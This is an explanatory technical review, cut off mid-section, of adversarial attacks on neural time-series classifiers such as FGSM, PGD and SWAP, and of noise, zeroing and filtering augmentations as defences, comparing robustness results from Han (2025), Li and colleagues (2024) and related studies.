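# Time-series augmentations as defences against adversarial examples: robustness gains, training time and accuracy

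## What is an adversarial attack on a time series, and how is a defence scored?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a heartbeat trace or the readings of a motion sensor. Time-series classification is the task of giving each sequence one label from a fixed list, such as healthy or diseased. Neural networks do this well, but a very small, deliberately chosen change to the input can often make them give the wrong label. The changed input is called an adversarial example. One family of defences, which needs little computation, alters the series again before the network processes it, by adding random noise, setting parts of the series to zero or smoothing it. These alterations are called augmentations. The open questions are how much they protect the network and how they affect training time and accuracy on unaltered data. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial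 Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) measured all three, and much of the evidence comes from that one study.

### The data, and what a change of 0.1 means

GunPoint is the field's standard small example dataset. An actor either aims a replica gun at a target and returns it to a holster, or makes the pointing movement without the gun. The time series is the horizontal position of the actor's hand in each frame of a video of the movement. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2018 re-recording in which each series has 150 numbers, from five seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The classifier uses those numbers to compute a probability for "gun" and one for "point", and outputs the label with the higher probability.

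GunPoint belongs to the UCR archive, a public collection that the University of California, Riverside, began in 2002 with sixteen datasets and that has held 128 since 2018. The data come from medicine, motion capture, food spectroscopy, household electricity and elsewhere, and each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series. Some datasets are tiny. Beef has 30 test series, so one changed answer moves its accuracy by more than three percentage points. Dau and colleagues also warn against testing on a chosen part of the archive. They demonstrate the problem with a deliberately naive method that discards the first quarter of every series. It beats the standard baseline on all twenty datasets they picked, but on only 19 of the 85 datasets in the older archive. The warning is relevant to Han, who used all the data for one network but only two datasets per category for the other.

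Most of the archive is standardised (or z-normalised), which means that each series has had its mean subtracted from every value and the result divided by its standard deviation, giving it mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is useful for data like GunPoint's, where zooming the camera in or moving the actor closer changes the raw positions but not the standardised ones. A change of 0.1 in a standardised series is a tenth of that series' own standard deviation, whatever the original units.

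On raw data, a change of 0.1 is negligible if the values have a standard deviation of 10, but it swamps the signal if the standard deviation is 0.05. Dau and colleagues supplied the newer datasets raw where they could. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) reports that 9 of its 85 UCR datasets needed standardising by hand, and *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) reports that earlier contributors standardised some of the archive's datasets incorrectly. Han's description of the data mentions no standardising step, so the limit of 0.1 in those experiments may allow larger changes, relative to the signal, on some datasets than on others.

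Five networks recur in the studies of augmentation defences:

- InceptionTime averages several convolutional networks, which slide short learned filters along the series; their design follows Google's Inception image network.
- ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcut connections that let a signal skip layers.
- LSTM-FCN runs a recurrent network, which reads the series step by step, beside a convolutional one.
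- MACNN uses filters of several lengths and learns how much weight to give each.
- TS2Vec first learns, without labels, a numerical description of every time point, and a separate classifier then works from those descriptions.

### The attack as a maximisation

Write $X$ for the series, $Y$ for its true label, $f$ for the network and $\theta$ for its weights. The loss $L$ is the number that training pushes down; it grows as the network gives the true label less probability. An attacker wants it to go up, and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises it most within a set $S$ of permitted changes:

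$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(f(X+\delta,\theta),\,Y\big)$$

The set $S$ is the perturbation budget, which is commonly defined in one of two ways. A per-point limit ($L_\infty$) caps the change at each time point, $\max_t |\delta_t| \le \epsilon$. A Euclidean limit ($L_2$) caps the total change, $\sqrt{\sum_t \delta_t^2} \le \epsilon$. Moving all 150 points of a GunPoint series by 0.1 standard deviations gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.22. Under a Euclidean limit of 1.22, the attacker could instead move a single point by 1.22 standard deviations, which a per-point limit of 0.1 forbids. Most of the work here uses the per-point limit with $\epsilon = 0.1$, but *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (Kroll, 2025) notes that other studies have used values from 0.05 to 0.3 and that the choice of norm also varies.

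The oldest of the standard attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), takes a single step:

$$X' = X + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(f(X,\theta),Y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_X L$ has one entry $g_t$ per time point, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the series' value at that point rises. A small perturbation raises the loss by roughly $\sum_t g_t \delta_t$. If no $\delta_t$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, this sum is largest when every point moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is the perturbation the formula gives. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

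The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$X^{(0)} = X, \qquad X^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big(X^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(f(X^{(k)},\theta),Y)\big)\Big)$$

The clipping operator moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. *GENADA* (2026), which uses this iterated attack as a baseline for a newer one, sets $\alpha$ to at least $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so that the attack can reach the limit. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) is the same procedure from a random starting point near $X$. In Han's experiments the two are nearly identical, because every attack starts from random values within ±0.001, a hundredth of the budget, and BIM and PGD share a step size of 0.0005. Testing a defence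 against both is therefore closer to running one test than two.

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, first ran these attacks across the UCR archive, which then had 85 datasets. FGSM cut the accuracy of a ResNet by 43.2% on average, and BIM cut it by 56.89%. In one example, the network correctly labels a spectrograph of coffee beans as Robusta, but after a small perturbation it labels them as the more expensive Arabica. Short series were less affected, as one would expect when the attacker has fewer points to change and the change to each point is limited.

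Tests of augmentation defences also use three other attacks. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, with a constant that sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and changing the label. The gradient method (GM), from *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* by Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, randomly picks a class other than the predicted one and raises the network's confidence in it. Penalties on the size of the perturbation and on jumps between neighbouring points make the result smoother. *SWAP* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) instead targets the class with the second-highest confidence and raises it just above the original top class. If the network gives its top two classes 0.70 and 0.20, SWAP aims for about 0.43 and 0.47 and leaves the other classes unchanged.

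On InceptionTime with a limit of 0.1, SWAP changed 53.4% of predictions because it aims for an easier target, against 45.2% for FGSM, 44.5% for GM and 43.5% for BIM. Oddly, BIM changed fewer predictions than FGSM, even though it searches the same range of permitted changes more carefully. It probably stalled on some series. A low success rate can therefore reflect a weak run of an attack as well as a strong model.

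### What the attacker knows, and what an observer notices

All six attacks that Han uses are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. Kroll places grey-box attacks, where the attacker has partial knowledge, in between. Black-box attackers can partly make up for the missing gradients because adversarial examples transfer. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues point out that a series crafted against one network can be used on another.

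A successful attack can still be visible. FGSM moves each point up or down by the full 0.1, often in the opposite direction from its neighbours, so the perturbation is a sawtooth. Slight brightening and darkening of adjacent pixels disappears into the texture of a photograph, but a plotted series is one thin line, and a zigzag is easy to see where that line is flat. Dong and colleagues show the same attack on an image and a time series side by side.

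Smoothing the perturbation makes the attack harder to notice but less successful. In their tests, smoothing GM lowered the average Euclidean distance from 1.25 to 0.57 and the success rate from 44.5% to 32.4%. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) instead perturbs only the subsequence that best separates the classes.

### Two ways to defend

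Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on the training series. Adversarial training looks for weights with a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each series:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(f(X+\delta,\theta),Y\big)\Big]$$

In practice, the trainer runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the resulting series, and then attacks the updated network again. The inner maximisation makes training slow because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

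Han's version of adversarial training mixes natural series with adversarial ones generated by 40 PGD steps, but Han does not give the step size. If it was 0.0005, as in the test attacks, 40 steps could change a point by only about 0.02, a fifth of what the attacker is allowed at test time. The adversarially trained network would then be a weaker baseline for the augmentations than it should be.

An augmentation defence drops the inner maximisation, so no attack runs during training. It places an augmentation layer $A$ in front of the network, which then receives $A(X)$ instead of $X$. This adds little computation. $A$ is usually random, adding new noise or setting a new choice of points to zero at each pass. Gaussian filtering, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, is an exception because it applies the same operation every time.

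How $A$ can help depends on whether it stays in place after training. If it runs only in training, it can help only through the learned weights. At prediction the network computes $f(X+\delta)$, a fixed function, and a white-box attacker can compute its exact gradient. If $A$ also runs at prediction, the network computes $f(A(X+\delta))$. The augmentation then alters the perturbation too, and if it is random, the attacker computes the gradient of a slightly different function from the one that makes the next prediction. Han's random layer also runs at prediction, so the same test series can get different labels on different passes. Han therefore averaged five measurements of accuracy on untouched data. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, also keep their noise or Gaussian filter active during the attack. The score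 in such a test is not enough to tell whether a gain comes from better weights or from gradients that mislead the attacker.

### The scores

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test series that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The figure depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack within the same budget can only lower it, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

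Attack success rate is sometimes just 100% minus robust accuracy, but this depends on how it is defined. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test series correctly before an attack. The attack causes the model to misclassify 30 of those 80. Of the 20 series that were already misclassified, 15 keep their wrong label and 5 move to a different wrong label. Robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is 50% if it counts every series misclassified after the attack, 37.5% if it covers only the 80 series classified correctly beforehand, and 35% if it is the share of all 100 series whose predicted label changed.

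| What counts as a success | Successes | Attack success rate | Sum with robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong after the attack (Li and colleagues) | 50 of 100 | 50% | 100% |
| The label differs from the model's earlier one (Dong and colleagues) | 35 of 100 | 35% | 85% |
| The label was right before and is wrong after | 30 of 80 | 37.5% | 87.5% |

Only the first count is the complement of robust accuracy, and it includes the 20 series that the model had already misclassified, so an attack that did nothing would score 20%. A defence that lowers natural accuracy therefore raises this success rate even if it blocks every perturbation, and some of its apparent failures against attack may be ordinary errors. In a dataset with two classes, such as GunPoint, the second count also includes corrections as successful attacks, because a wrong label that changes must become the right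 one.

Results also differ between laboratories. Under PGD, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 64.8% against an undefended Inception network. Han reports a robust accuracy of 43.7% for an undefended InceptionTime, which is a success rate of 56.3% by Li's measure. The two success rates differ by more than eight points, although both studies used the same archive and closely related networks. Li and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 rounds and Han for 1,000, and the two trained their networks separately. Comparisons within one study are therefore far more reliable than comparisons across studies.

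The last measure, mean success distance, is the average Euclidean distance between the original series and the attacked one, over the attacks that succeed. If it rises when a defence is added, the attacks that still succeed make larger changes on average. It means little for FGSM, which moves every point by the full budget regardless of the defence. For the other attacks, a defence that blocks some of them also changes which series the average covers, so the distance needs to be interpreted alongside the success rate.

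## What does each augmentation do to a series and to a perturbation?

Han's augmentation layer can perform five operations: jitter, Gaussian noise, random zeroing, segment zeroing and Gaussian filtering. Scaling, a sixth, is common in ordinary training, but Han did not use it. For any one set of random numbers, all six have the same form:

$$A(X) = MX + n$$

Here $n$ is a list of numbers to add to the series, and $M$ is a matrix, a grid of multipliers that builds each output value from the input values. An attacked series comes out as

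$$A(X+\delta) = A(X) + M\delta$$

The network's input is therefore the augmented clean series plus $M\delta$. Adding $n$ does not change the $M\delta$ term, so only $M$ can remove any of the perturbation.

For example, six consecutive points in a series might rise steadily by 0.2: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2. An attacker who alternately adds and subtracts 0.1, much as FGSM often does, turns this slope into a staircase: 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 1.1, 1.1.

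### Jitter and Gaussian noise

Jitter adds random noise at randomly chosen points:

$$X'_t = X_t + m_t u_t, \qquad m_t \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p), \qquad u_t \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-a, a)$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $u_t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-a$ and $a$. Han sets $p$ to 0.75 and the noise level $a$ to 1. Gaussian noise has no mask and adds a normally distributed number at every point:

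$$X'_t = X_t + z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

Han uses a mean $\mu$ of 0 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3. Names for the operations vary between papers: *An empirical survey of data augmentation for time series classification* (Iwana and Uchida, 2020) defines jitter as noise, typically Gaussian, at every time point, which is Han's second operation, not the first.

Both jitter and Gaussian noise are large compared with the attack. Han's jitter adds a uniform random number between −1 and 1 to three quarters of the points. Such a number has a variance of 1/3, so the jitter has a variance of 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, five times the attacker's limit of 0.1. At any given point, jitter exceeds 0.1 in size with a probability of 67.5%. For Gaussian noise the probability is about 74%, despite its smaller standard deviation, because it changes every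 point.

If jitter adds 0.6, 0, −0.3, 0.8, −0.5 and 0 to the six attacked points, they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 1.5, 0.6 and 1.1, and the slope and the staircase are no longer visible. But the whole perturbation is still there, because $M$ is the identity matrix for both kinds of noise and so $M\delta = \delta$.

A perturbation of 0.1 can raise the loss more than jitter five times its size, because the attacker chooses the sign of every change, while the noise has random signs and its effects mostly cancel. As a rough calculation, take a series of 150 points where the loss has a gradient of size $g$ at every point. A perturbation of 0.1 in the harmful direction at each point raises the loss by 150 × 0.1 × $g$, or 15$g$. The summed effect of jitter has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √150 × $g$, or about 6.1$g$, and that of Gaussian noise about 3.7$g$. The attack's effect grows in proportion to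 the length of the series, but the noise's effect grows only with the square root of the length, so on 300 points the figures are 30$g$ for the attack and 8.7$g$ for jitter. A linear approximation is crude for changes as large as 0.5, but it explains how a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail under a much smaller perturbation.

Training on noisy series can still help. A difference of 0.1 at a single point carries almost no information when the noise there has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the network has to rely on patterns that extend over many points. Li and colleagues describe the effect in terms of frequency, or how quickly a component of the series rises and falls. On their account, noise masks the fast components without removing them, and a network that learns to remove noise might still detect a fast perturbation.

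The noise also masks fast components of the signal. Ryu, Yoon and colleagues (2024), who propose *SimPSI*, a method for protecting important frequencies during augmentation, point out that jitter adds the same amount of noise at every frequency. Slow components are usually strong enough to remain visible, but subtle fast ones often are not, and detecting abnormal heartbeats can depend on them. Iwana and Uchida add that jitter assumes noise is typical of the dataset. That is reasonable for sensor or brain recordings, but less so for UCR datasets such as Adiac and Fish, whose "time series" are the outlines of objects in images.

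### Random zeroing and segment zeroing

Random zeroing deletes single points:

$$X'_t = X_t\,(1 - m_t), \qquad m_t \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Han sets $p$ to 0.5, so on average half the series becomes zero. $M$ is now a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each point the mask keeps and a 0 for each point it removes. If the mask removes the first, third and sixth of the attacked points, the network receives 0, 0.3, 0, 0.7, 1.1, 0. This removes three of the six changes, along with the three values they were added to. Since the mask selects points regardless of their values, the ratio of perturbation to signal stays about the same.

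Segment zeroing removes whole runs of points. Han's algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose random lengths $l_i$ and random starting points $s_i$ for several segments.
2. For each segment, build a mask $m_i$ that is 0 from $s_i$ to $s_i + l_i$ and 1 elsewhere.
3. Combine the masks, so that a point survives only if no segment covers it.
4. Multiply the series by the combined mask.

The segments total 25% of the series, and each covers at most 5%. On a series of 300 points, this removes up to 75 points, in segments of at most 15. (The formula in the second step includes both endpoints, so a literal implementation would zero one more point per segment.) The algorithm allows segments to overlap, so five segments of 15 points, placed independently, would cover about 68 points on average instead of 75. Neighbouring segments can also merge into a longer gap.

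The two operations remove different kinds of information. In GunPoint, the actor's hand moves little from one video frame to the next, so the remaining frames still trace the movement if half are removed at random. Zeroing a segment of seven frames removes a continuous quarter of a second, which may include the moment when the hand reaches the holster. Because it removes consecutive points, segment zeroing can also remove an entire perturbation if the attacker has confined it to a short subsequence. If the perturbation covers the whole series, at least three quarters of it remains.

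The effect of setting a point to zero also depends on the dataset. In a standardised series, zero is the mean, so a deleted point takes an unremarkable value. In a raw series that stays near 50, every deleted point becomes an extreme outlier, and the augmented series is largely jumps between 50 and 0. Han uses the same settings for every dataset.

Random masks also affect how an attacker computes the perturbation. The output does not depend on points that the mask sets to zero, so their gradient is zero. If FGSM computes its gradient through the random zeroing layer, it moves only the half of the points that the mask kept. The next pass uses a new mask, which deletes half of the moved points, so only about a quarter of all points reach the network with a perturbation. An iterated attack largely avoids this problem because each step uses a new mask. Over Han's 1,000 steps of 0.0005, the mask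 keeps each point about 500 times, enough to move it by up to 0.25 if its gradient keeps the same sign, which is more than the perturbation limit of 0.1.

### Gaussian filtering

The weights that Gaussian filtering gives to neighbouring points follow a bell curve and add up to 1:

$$X'_t = \sum_k w_k X_{t+k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-j^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Han's filter covers 10 points and has a $\sigma$ of 5, which makes it close to a plain ten-point moving average. The window extends less than one standard deviation to either side of its centre, where a bell curve is still fairly flat. If the ten weights are symmetric, the two central ones are about 0.116 each and the two outermost about 0.078 each.

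A window of ten points has no middle point, so a symmetric filter of this length returns values that lie halfway between two of the original time points. Han does not say how the implementation handles this. In the example, filtering the unattacked slope gives 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, which is the same slope half a step ahead.

Filtering the attacked staircase gives exactly the same six numbers, because each +0.1 in the window has a −0.1 at the mirror position with the same weight, and the two cancel. If the weights sit one half-step off centre, about 0.7% of the perturbation remains, which makes no practical difference. An attack that adds a constant +0.1 uses the same budget at every point, but it passes through the filter unchanged because the weighted average of ten values of 0.1 is 0.1.

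Most perturbations lie between these extremes. The table gives the share of a sine-wave perturbation that survives a symmetric version of Han's filter.

| Length of one full wave | Share of the perturbation that survives |
|---|---|
| 2 points (alternating) | 0% |
| 4 points | 10% |
| 10 points | 10% |
| 20 points | 68% |
| 40 points | 91% |
| Infinite (constant) | 100% |

The filter shrinks a perturbation of ±0.1 with independent random signs to a typical size of 0.03. It smooths the signal in the same way, so a spike of height 1 at a single point becomes a bump about 0.12 high and ten points wide. This is harmless if an attacker added the spike, but if the spike was the sharp peak of a heartbeat, the filter has damaged a real feature of the signal.

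An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some reason to remove fast components in particular. When they modified the SWAP attack to favour fast perturbations, its success rate against an undefended Inception network rose only from 73.6% to 73.8%, but the average Euclidean distance of the successful attacks fell from 1.06 to 0.74. The attack needed smaller perturbations to succeed about as often, which suggests that the network was especially sensitive to fast variation.

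An attacker can adjust to the filter, however, by computing the attack's gradient through it. The gradient at each point is then a weighted average of the network's gradients at neighbouring points, so its sign changes less often along the series. The resulting perturbation varies more slowly, and more of it passes through the filter. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, Clymer and colleagues, 2022) measured the same contrast on speech and electrical recordings. Filtering out high frequencies weakened ordinary attacks, but a perturbation restricted to the frequencies of the original data largely survived.

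### Scaling

Scaling multiplies the whole series by one random factor:

$$X'_t = \alpha X_t, \qquad \alpha \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2)$$

Jitter and scaling both entered this field largely through work on wearable sensors. In *Data Augmentation of Wearable Sensor Data for Parkinson's Disease Monitoring*, Um, Pfister and colleagues (2017) wanted a network to distinguish abnormally slow movement from involuntary movement using wrist accelerometer data. They had data from only 25 patients, so they created extra training examples by altering the existing ones. For jitter, they added random values that imitated sensor noise, with a standard deviation that was itself random and typically about 0.02. For scaling, they drew the factor $\alpha$ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Adding noise to training data is an older idea, but *Rapid Augmentations for Time Series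 (RATS)* (2026), a software library, still cites Um and colleagues for both operations.

They wanted better accuracy on new patients and tested no attacks. Jitter left accuracy at 77.5%, and scaling raised it to 79.5%, compared with 82.6% for random rotation of the sensor's axes. They warned that scaling can make a label wrong, because the intensity of a movement helps distinguish the two conditions.

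As a defence, scaling has an obvious weakness. Applied to an attacked series, it gives

$$\alpha(X+\delta) = \alpha X + \alpha\delta, \qquad \frac{\lVert \alpha\delta \rVert}{\lVert \alpha X \rVert} = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert X \rVert}$$

Scaling by $\alpha = 1.1$ turns the six attacked points into 0.33, 0.33, 0.77, 0.77, 1.21, 1.21. The whole series is 10% larger, including the steps of the staircase, so the staircase keeps its shape. Most networks are sensitive to amplitude, so some borderline predictions may change, but there is no reason for the changes to favour the correct label. If the software standardises each series after scaling, even this effect disappears, because dividing by the new standard deviation cancels $\alpha$.

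Scaling also does little to disrupt the attack. It multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same positive number, and FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the sign of each entry. The attack still changes slightly, because the network's gradient at $\alpha X$ may differ from that at $X$. Any substantial gain in robustness would therefore have to come from training.

### The sizes compared, and Han's argument about gradients

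The third column of the next table puts the settings on a common scale, the root-mean-square change per point on a standardised series, whose squared values average 1. For example, deleting half the points gives √0.5, or 0.71. Han did not test scaling, so the scaling row uses Um and colleagues' setting.

| Augmentation | Setting | Typical change per point | What remains of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
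| Jitter | Probability 0.75, level 1 | 0.5 | All of it |
| Gaussian noise | $\sigma$ = 0.3 | 0.3 | All of it |
| Random zeroing | Probability 0.5 | 0.71 | Half of the points, on average |
| Segment zeroing | 25% in segments of up to 5% | Up to about 0.5 | About three quarters of the points or more |
| Gaussian filtering | 10 points, $\sigma$ = 5 | Depends on the series | None to all, depending on its frequency |
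| Scaling | $\sigma$ = 0.1 | 0.1 | All of it, in proportion |

Random zeroing changes the series most, by seven times the attacker's limit at any point. All four of Han's random operations change a standardised series more than the attack does, which is one reason to expect some loss of accuracy on untouched data.

Han argues theoretically that a random layer makes a perturbation less damaging. The attacker's pass through the model differs from the pass that makes the prediction, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the gradient.

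This argument applies best to the two zeroing operations, whose masks $M$ change from pass to pass. With noise, $M$ is always the identity matrix, so a mismatch can arise only because the network's gradient differs between noisy copies of the series. The argument does not cover Gaussian filtering on its own, because the filter is not random. An attacker who computes gradients through the filter gets a perturbation that lines up exactly with the gradient of the filtered network. Any gain against such an attacker must have another source, such as the removal of fast components to which the network is sensitive.

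### Could scaling help through training?

Training on altered series changes the loss that the network minimises. For small changes, the average loss over all possible draws of noise is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(X+n)\big] \approx L(X) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_t \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial X_t^2}$$

The second term measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as each point moves. Training with noise therefore favours weights for which the loss stays flat when any point of the series changes. The corresponding result for scaling is

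$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\alpha X)\big] \approx L(X) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, X^{\top} H X$$

where $H$ is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. This term involves only one direction, the line from zero through $X$. A GunPoint series can vary in 150 independent directions, and scaling flattens the loss along one of them.

A standardised series of 150 points has a Euclidean length of about 12.2, so a scaling factor of 1.1 moves it by 1.22, exactly as far as an attacker who moves every point by 0.1. But scaling moves the series only along the line through $X$ and the origin, while the attacker picks the direction that does the most harm, which may be unrelated to that line. The effect of training on scaled series could still spread further than one direction in 150, because each series supplies its own direction and all of them shape the same weights. Experiments are needed to test whether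 it does.

The results in *ODE guided Neural Data Augmentation Techniques for Time Series Data* (Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar, 2019) suggest that the direction of a change matters a great deal, although the paper did not test scaling. Sarkar and colleagues trained a ResNet on altered copies of eight UCR datasets and then attacked it with FGSM and BIM. In one version, they changed each point by an amount that depended on the slope of the series, in the direction that most affected the classifier's output. On Adiac, this raised accuracy under FGSM from 3.1% to 45.3%. Changes based only on the slope, with no information from the classifier, raised it to 6.4%. When they kept the sizes from the first version but chose the signs at random, accuracy was lower. The first version resembles adversarial training because it needs the classifier's gradient, which scaling does not use.

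No published study of general time series, heart traces, wearable sensors, brain recordings or radio signals appears to have tested scaling itself against adversarial examples in classification, though audio research may contain one. Surveys of augmentation do not include such a test either. *Data Augmentation for Time-Series Classification* (Gao, Liu and Li, 2023) compared nearly twenty techniques on 15 UCR datasets, but by their effect on ordinary accuracy rather than robustness. In forecasting, however, researchers have tested multiplicative noise, which is closely related to scaling.

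The closest test in classification, *Active Poisoning* (2024), studies backdoor attacks on brain–computer interfaces, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a hidden pattern later triggers a chosen label. Augmenting the brain recordings with noise, multiplication or frequency shifts generally gave no significant protection on the four datasets. This is weak evidence about how scaling would perform against FGSM or PGD, because those attacks exploit a network trained on clean data, whereas a backdoor is already in the weights when training ends.

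## Do noise and filtering on their own make attacks fail?

Added noise leaves a perturbation intact, and a Gaussian filter removes only its rapidly changing part, so neither is guaranteed to stop an attack. In the largest test of the two, Li and colleagues ran five attacks against five networks on all 128 UCR datasets. They trained each network without a defence, behind a layer of white noise (noise whose values at different points are unrelated), and behind a Gaussian filter. Both defences lowered the success rate of every attack on every network, usually by about ten percentage points, but the stronger attacks still succeeded more than half the time against most of the networks.

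| Network | PGD, no defence | PGD, noise | PGD, filter | SWAP, no defence | SWAP, noise | SWAP, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 64.8% | 54.0% | 56.8% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| LSTM-FCN | 63.9% | 51.2% | 59.9% | 72.6% | 64.4% | 71.3% |
| MACNN | 51.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 58.0% | 55.9% | 48.1% |
| ResNet18 | 86.9% | 65.9% | 73.7% | 90.7% | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| TS2Vec | 50.8% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 65.1% | 54.0% | 52.5% |
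| Average | 63.5% | 51.2% | 53.5% | 72.0% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The defences look better against PGD than against SWAP. Noise lowers the average success rate of PGD by 12.3 points but that of SWAP by only 8.6. SWAP is the stronger attack, so it is the better test of the defences. Noise lowered SWAP's success rate by just 2.1 points on MACNN, and filtering lowered it by 1.3 points on LSTM-FCN.

Li and colleagues conclude that noise generally protects more than filtering. That holds for Inception, LSTM-FCN and ResNet18, but filtering did better than noise against all five attacks on MACNN and four of the five on TS2Vec. They compare only one setting of each defence and don't report the noise level or the filter width. A wider filter or weaker noise might reverse the order.

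The choice of network affects attack success more than either defence does. Without a defence, PGD succeeds 50.8% of the time on TS2Vec and 86.9% of the time on ResNet18, a gap of 36 points. The largest gain from a defence in the study is 21 points, when noise lowers PGD's success rate on ResNet18 to 65.9%. That is still slightly higher than the rate on Inception with no defence.

These success rates also count errors that the networks make without an attack. On Inception, LSTM-FCN and MACNN, noise lowered ordinary test accuracy, which added such errors, but the success rates still fell. The protection for series that these networks classify correctly is therefore probably better than the table suggests. On TS2Vec, training with the augmentations raised test accuracy, so part of the apparent protection may come from fewer ordinary errors.

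It is also somewhat unclear which attack this study means by "PGD". One figure caption labels it "PGD (GM)", and the text describes it as choosing its target class at random, which GM does but standard PGD does not. If the attack was closer to GM, that would be another reason not to compare the PGD column with the PGD results in Han.

### Frequency-shaped attacks and the size of the perturbation

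The other three attacks are versions of SWAP with an extra term in the attacker's objective. One penalises the size of the perturbation. Another, COS, rewards a small angle between the original series and the attacked one, and its results are almost the same as plain SWAP's. The third, the FFT attack, uses the fast Fourier transform at each step to split the perturbation into waves of different frequencies. It then gives more weight to the slow waves, converts the result back and penalises it, which pushes the perturbation towards fast waves.

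The FFT attack is the most successful of the five on every undefended network, though it beats plain SWAP by only 0.1 to 1.4 points. Its main advantage is that its perturbations are smaller. On the undefended ResNet18, successful perturbations have an average Euclidean distance of 0.32, against 0.50 for SWAP. Noise cut the FFT attack's success rate on ResNet18 from 90.8% to 76.3%, and filtering cut it to 81.0%. The success rate of plain SWAP fell by almost exactly the same amounts.

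The defences differ more in how they change the size of the successful perturbations. For SWAP, the mean success distances are:

| Network | No defence | Noise | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.06 | 1.55 | 0.94 |
| LSTM-FCN | 1.15 | 2.06 | 0.85 |
| MACNN | 0.83 | 1.45 | 0.93 |
| ResNet18 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.72 |
| TS2Vec | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.88 |

Noise raised the distance for all 25 pairs of network and attack. Filtering raised it for the 15 pairs on MACNN, ResNet18 and TS2Vec, and lowered it for the 10 on Inception and LSTM-FCN. Li and colleagues describe the overall effect of filtering on distance as slight, except that attacks that had needed only a very small perturbation (a distance below 0.1) needed a noticeably larger one against filtered networks.

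The average distance of successful attacks can fall even if filtering makes no series easier to attack. Suppose an attacker needs distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 to change the labels of three series, an average of 1.0. If a defence stops the attack on the third series and leaves the other two unchanged, the average over the remaining successes falls to 0.75.

The increase in perturbation size under noise is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Li and colleagues take it to mean that a successful attack needs a larger perturbation, which is probably part of the explanation. But their attacks ran for 100 rounds and computed each round's gradient under new noise, so each step was partly random. Random movement makes the perturbation larger without making it more effective, so its size can grow even when a more careful attacker would need no larger a perturbation than without the noise.

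The distances also suggest that Li and colleagues, who give no per-point limit, allowed a larger perturbation budget than the one in Han. Under PGD, LSTM-FCN with noise has a mean success distance of 2.44. With a limit of 0.1 per point, an attack would have to move about 600 points by the full amount to reach that distance, and many UCR series are shorter than that.

### Do networks depend on fast detail?

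Li and colleagues explain their results by arguing that ordinarily trained networks depend too much on local detail, meaning differences between nearby points. An attacker can exploit this by adding small, rapid fluctuations. In their view, noise and filtering both spoil local detail during training, so the network has to learn from the broader shape of the series, which is harder to alter with small changes.

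Their argument uses autocorrelation, which measures how similar a series is to a copy of itself shifted by some number of points, called the lag $\tau$. On average, white noise changes the autocorrelation $R$ only at lag zero:

$$R_{x+n}(\tau) = R_x(\tau) + \begin{cases}\sigma^2 & \text{if } \tau = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

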